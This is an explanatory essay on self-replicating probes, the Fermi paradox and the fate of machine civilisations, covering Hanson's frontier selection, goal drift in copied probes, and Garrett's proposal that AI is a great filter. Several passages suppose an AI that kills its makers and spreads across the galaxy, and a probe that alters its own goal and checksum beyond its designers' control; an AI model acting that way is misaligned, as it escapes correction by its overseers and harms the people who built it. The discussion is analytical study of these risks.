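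The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation wouldn't build self-reproducing probes, because they could multiply without limit and overrun the galaxy. They also argued that aggressive civilisations tend to destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so those that survive long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to want an empire.

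This reply works only if nearly every civilisation refrains from releasing probes. Suppose there have been 1,000 civilisations, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of never releasing one. The chance that none of them released a probe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this kind of objection, which other astronomers have called the "monocultural fallacy".

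Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down self-reproducing probes. This avoids the problem, since only one civilisation would have to do it, if it started early enough. But the hunters would have to be near every star where a probe might turn up, including ours, so they too would have spread across the galaxy.

Tipler's argument also has a weakness, because an inactive 30-gram machine on an asteroid could easily escape our notice. We can be confident that nothing has taken the solar system apart for raw materials, but much less confident that nothing has ever visited.

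### Which optimisers would leave home?

A paperclip maximiser would have reason to spread to other stars, because they have matter it could turn into paperclips. The same is true of any system whose goal has no upper limit and counts results equally wherever and whenever they happen. A system that only has to keep one building at 20 degrees would gain nothing by spreading to other stars.

Impatience also weakens the case for leaving. Suppose an AI halves the value of a result for every century it has to wait. A colony that starts producing after 500 years is then worth 1/32 as much as one that produces the same amount starting today. There are roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years, and at 500 years per hop the probes would need 5,000 years to reach the furthest. If all those stars became productive then, together they would be worth less than a hundred-billionth of one productive star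 today.

Even an optimiser with a limited goal could expand to protect what it has. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a nearby exploding star could destroy a civilisation that stayed in one place. A civilisation might also claim distant galaxies only to stop a rival from using them against it, and might expect the rival to reason the same way. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to preserve one museum could send huge numbers of probes into space to guard it.

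The energy required is unlikely to stop an optimiser from sending probes to other stars. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, which would need 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about half a day's output from a large power station. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would provide a probe for each of the 10,000 nearby stars.

A better reason to stay is that colonies can become enemies. By the time an AI learned that a colony ten light years away had changed its goal, the colony would have had ten years to prepare. The museum guard would have to decide whether it had more to fear from strangers or from its own distant copies. According to Ivliev, the astronomer Sergey Popov proposes that rational AI might see no point in expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that such an AI could still want backups and scientific knowledge, and would keep its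 probes few, slow and under control. Popov and Ivliev could both be right about different machines, since rationality doesn't determine a machine's goals.

Haqq-Misra and Baum, in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), argue that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain, and that civilisations which grow slowly may be just as intelligent. Geometry supports the first claim, because a sphere of colonies that expands at a constant speed grows by only about 0.3 per cent a year after its first 1,000 years, and the rate keeps falling. But a civilisation can keep spreading without growing exponentially. Their point about intelligence is better, because it means that a civilisation's failure to reach us is poor evidence that it was stupid.

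### How clever would a probe have to be?

Someone has to design the first probe, and that would take a great deal of intelligence. Neither a plant nor the Morris worm could do it, because the design calls for reliable spacecraft, factories that can work with whatever materials they find, and a plan that covers everything from mining to navigation.

Once built, probes may need much less intelligence to keep reproducing. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns, and an oak tree does this without understanding anything. A probe's surroundings would also be fairly predictable, since it needs a star for power and some rock for materials. Ivliev adds that probes needn't copy themselves perfectly or completely. They could carry spare parts, repair one another and scavenge from those that had failed.

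The probes don't have to be reliable to spread. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that expansion continues as long as copying outpaces failure. If every probe builds three copies and half the copies fail, each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last. If three quarters fail, each generation is a quarter smaller and the probes eventually die out.

So a probe could work like an elaborate computer worm, following rules its designers wrote millions of years earlier. Like the Morris worm, it would then be easier to stop, because every copy would react in the same way. A probe that could learn would be harder to stop, but it might also learn to do something its makers never intended.

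### What competition does at the frontier

The designers' intentions may not last. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that the settlers at the front of a colonisation wave will eventually be the kind that spreads fastest. He assumes that colonies differ in what they want, that nobody controls them all, and that a star belongs to whoever reaches it first. He also assumes that the wave has travelled far enough for selection to have its full effect.

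Suppose a new colony can afford to launch one probe, and its resources double every 50 years. The next star is 10 light years away, the trip takes 100 years, and only one probe in 16 survives it. The colony can leave as soon as it can expect one survivor, or wait and send many more:

| | Launches after 200 years | Launches after 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probes launched | 16 | 256 |
| Expected survivors | 1 | 16 |
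| Time to advance 10 light years | 300 years | 500 years |
| Distance covered in 3 million years | 100,000 light years | 60,000 light years |

Colonies that wait longer before launching probes have far more descendants at each step, but those that launch sooner reach the empty stars first. Any that launched even sooner would die out on average. This matches one of Hanson's results, that at the very front of the expansion only one of all the probes a colony launches survives to found another. Such colonies put everything they have into the next launch, leaving nothing for art, comfort or long-term plans.

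Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. Colonists who fell behind would mostly hurry after the others and ignore resources that take a long time to exploit. He acknowledges saying little about slower waves of settlers with other preferences, who might arrive later and use what the first wave left. This gap is important because most of the settled universe would be far behind the front.

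Bostrom described a related danger in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines people who live as software and can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. Anyone who uses the best available program for arithmetic or negotiation has an advantage over someone who does it themselves. If this goes on long enough, a very productive economy might contain no conscious beings. In another scenario, the minds survive but only work, because humour, love and play take time and no longer help anyone compete.

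It isn't obvious that minds worth having must lose. Like the patient paperclip maximiser, a civilisation that wanted happy lives could spread first and create most of those lives later, so keeping its values might slow it only slightly. Suppose two civilisations start expanding at the same time, some distance apart, and the faster one can fly past stars that the slower one has settled. The faster one eventually surrounds the slower, which ends up with a ball of stars whose size is roughly:

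radius = distance between the starting points ÷ (2 × the fraction by which it is slower)

If two probes start 1,000 light years apart and one is 1 per cent slower, the slower one gets a ball of space 50,000 light years in radius, about the size of our galaxy. If it is only one part in a million slower, the radius is 500 million light years. A small handicap would therefore leave plenty of room for worthwhile lives, but only a tiny share of the reachable universe.

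Selection may not favour the fastest settlers, either. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that selection on a cosmic scale might eliminate species that advertise themselves. If something attacks conspicuous neighbours, quiet species would survive, and the fastest settlers might be the easiest to find.

### Could intelligence disappear again?

Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002) takes the idea of selection further. In the novel, humans explore the galaxy and discover that no species has stayed conscious for its whole history. Some have kept travelling between the stars for millions of years without being conscious. The astronomer Milan Ćirković examines this as a serious hypothesis in an essay also called *Permanence*.

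One of Schroeder's characters argues that thought is useful for unfamiliar problems, so a species that no longer meets any will gradually lose it. Our ancestors must once have had to think hard about throwing a rock, and now we can do it without thinking. The character expects that a species which had really mastered physics could likewise maintain its technology by instinct. Another comparison is with crocodiles. People could live in a swamp with the help of machines, but sooner or later a war or a breakdown would disrupt the society that kept the machines going. The crocodiles would then take over again, because they only need to swim and eat.

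Ćirković thinks the hypothesis has a clear weakness, which is that an advanced civilisation could see the danger and build layers of safeguards, each taking over if the one before it failed. Any single layer would fail eventually, but he sees no reason why the civilisation couldn't keep adding more. He also notes that sudden catastrophes have often decided which species survive on Earth, and that being well adapted to ordinary conditions helps little in a catastrophe.

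The story also conflates skill, the ability to acquire new skills, and consciousness. In Chollet's terms, a species that does physics by instinct has kept a skill but lost the ability to acquire new ones. A species with either of these might or might not be conscious. But the hypothesis is quite plausible for probes. If every asteroid presents much the same problems, equipment for learning adds to a probe's launch weight and is of little use. Very intelligent designers might therefore start a line of probes whose later generations, like acorns, can reproduce but have little ability to learn.

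### How the race might never start

Selection needs variation, and machines can copy information far more accurately than living things can. Suppose each copy of a probe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed change to its goal. The chance that the goal is unchanged along a given line of descent is 99.7 per cent after three hops, but about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000) after 10,000 hops.

That comparison explains why Armstrong and Sandberg disagree with Hanson. His settlers make short trips and have thousands of generations to change. In their plan, probes fly directly to distant galaxies and could settle nearly every star in two or three generations, which leaves little time for selection to change them. *Space races*, a later paper that builds on their plan, cautions that it isn't designed for maximum speed, so competition within the civilisation might lead to a different strategy.

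Better checking would help even with short hops. Before switching on a new copy, a probe could calculate a checksum of the copy's plan, a number that almost always changes if the plan does, and compare it with the original's checksum. A 64-bit checksum would miss about one random error in 18 billion billion. Copying errors produced new parasites in Ray's Tierra, but a careful designer could make such errors so rare that there would probably be none in the whole galaxy.

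Variation can also arise without random errors. A probe intelligent enough to improve its own design could deliberately change its plan and calculate a new checksum, so a simple probe may be safer in this respect than a clever one. Different groups might also launch probes with different goals, and perfect copying would preserve those differences for selection to act on.

Preventing that would take an agreement, or a single authority, before the first launch. Hanson (2003), in a mailing-list post, says that nobody can take over from evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Bostrom thought that only a single authority, able to make and enforce decisions for everyone, could reliably prevent the futures he described. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast says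 that all humans currently live on or near one planet, but we won't be able to coordinate once we are too widely dispersed.

An authority of that kind could do terrible things, and people might reasonably prefer to risk the competition. But the authority wouldn't have to last forever to matter. If it gave every early probe the same goal and an accurate way of copying that goal, latecomers would find most stars already occupied.

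### What a silent sky implies about AI catastrophe

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and some people suspect that AI is the reason. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that civilisations typically develop dangerous AI before they can settle other planets, and that it ends them within about 200 years. He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the chances that they lead to life, intelligence and technology, and then by how long a civilisation lasts. With optimistic figures it reduces to:

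civilisations in our galaxy now = 0.01 × average lifetime in years

A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, so it is no surprise that our radio telescopes haven't found any.

But 0.01 also means that a new civilisation appears every century, or 50 million in the past 5 billion years. If one in a million had produced an AI that killed its makers and then spread, there would have been 50 such AIs, and nearly all would have had time to cross the galaxy. Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well adapted to space travel.

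What the AI does after the catastrophe is therefore crucial:

| Outcome | What we would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| AI-driven weapons start a war that destroys both people and machines | Silence |
| The AI kills its makers and stays at home | Silence, or one unusual star |
| The AI kills its makers and spreads discreetly | Little or nothing, unless we find a probe |
| The AI kills its makers and uses all the matter it can reach | Large changes to the sky, or no Earth |

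Garrett's example of a nuclear war started by automated weapons belongs in the top row and would explain the silence. His other example, a superintelligent AI that kills its makers with an engineered virus, explains it only if the AI then stays at home, dies out or hides. The machines that people fear most, with unlimited goals and the ability to take over, would be the easiest to detect. Garrett's figures may also be too optimistic. Biologists often give estimates many orders of magnitude lower, and if those are right, the sky would be silent even if AI destroyed no civilisations.

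Armstrong and Sandberg object that any explanation based on extinction requires disaster to strike every civilisation before it launches a probe. Some civilisations might settle several planets before developing dangerous AI, and one exception would be enough to defeat the explanation. This objection is much stronger if the galaxy has millions of civilisations than if it has three.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation in which expansion is common in the universe as a whole. The paper defines a civilisation as loud if it spreads fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the space it occupies. Its model has three parameters: how often loud civilisations appear, how fast they spread, and how steeply the chance of their appearing rises with time.

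The last number comes from the idea that evolution had to pass several very unlikely steps to produce something like us. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all in time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life ought to appear in the distant future, and humanity looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest that this is because loud civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no untouched planets where new ones could arise, so any civilisation must arise before then.

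Fast probes could be most of the way here before we saw any sign of them. Suppose a loud civilisation starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90 per cent of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we would first see it after a billion years, and its probes would arrive only 111 million years later. At 10 per cent of light speed, we would have 9 billion years' warning. Since we don't see any altered regions, Hanson and colleagues infer that loud civilisations, if they exist, spread very fast. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

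These figures assume that our own date is a typical starting date for a loud civilisation, and that we would recognise a region one of them had changed. In the model, a loud civilisation could be an AI that had replaced its makers, or the makers themselves. Seeing no loud civilisations is poor evidence that AI takeovers are rare, because we wouldn't see the fastest-spreading ones until shortly before they arrived.

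The model does limit explanations like Garrett's. Suppose loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones, as one might from ours. To expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, we must assume that fewer than one in 10,000 becomes loud. If each quiet civilisation lasts a million years, to expect that one is active now we must assume that only about one in 10 million becomes loud. AI could help explain such low odds only if it usually stops its makers from spreading and does not spread itself.

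### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

People on Earth can usually decide how to deal with a dangerous system without deciding whether it is intelligent. That question is harder to avoid when the system may be all that is left. Armstrong and Sandberg say that if we are the first civilisation, our descendants could expand into a universe that would otherwise be empty and without value. Whether our descendants would add any value depends on what kind of thing they are.

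Suppose there are three universes. Acorn-like probes fill the first, copying themselves until they run out of rock. Brilliant machines fill the second, where they prove theorems and build beautiful cities but feel nothing. The third contains creatures that are no cleverer than dogs but enjoy their lives. The machines are the most intelligent, but if only experience has value, only the third universe is worth anything. The word "intelligent" is a poor guide to what matters here, and the important question is whether a universe contains anyone whose life can go well or badly.

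Some philosophers would see more value in the second universe. In 1903 G. E. Moore imagined a beautiful world and an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. Someone who agrees with him might be glad of the cities and theorems. But even on this view, most people would probably feel something important was missing, just as a library seems pointless if nobody will ever read the books.

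Garrett warns that the continued presence of consciousness in the universe may depend on strict regulation of AI. This assumes that the machines replacing us wouldn't be conscious. If they were, the death of everyone on Earth would still be a catastrophe, but what came afterwards might have value. It therefore matters whether we would be building Bostrom's economy without conscious beings or a civilisation of happy machines, and we couldn't tell which from intelligence tests or from the machines' success at spreading.

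Consciousness wouldn't guarantee a good future either. Man and Damasio want to give robots feelings partly because feelings might help robots look after themselves. If feelings do help, competition at the frontier could favour probes that suffer whenever they are damaged or fall behind, and a universe full of such probes might be worse than an empty one.

A mistake would also be very hard to correct. Exact copying could protect a good goal from selection, but it would protect a bad one equally well, and by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures a single launch of fusion-powered probes could carry that bad goal to 762 million galaxies. The journeys would take up to billions of years, so a civilisation with no rivals would lose very little by first spending a few thousand years finding out which machines can feel.
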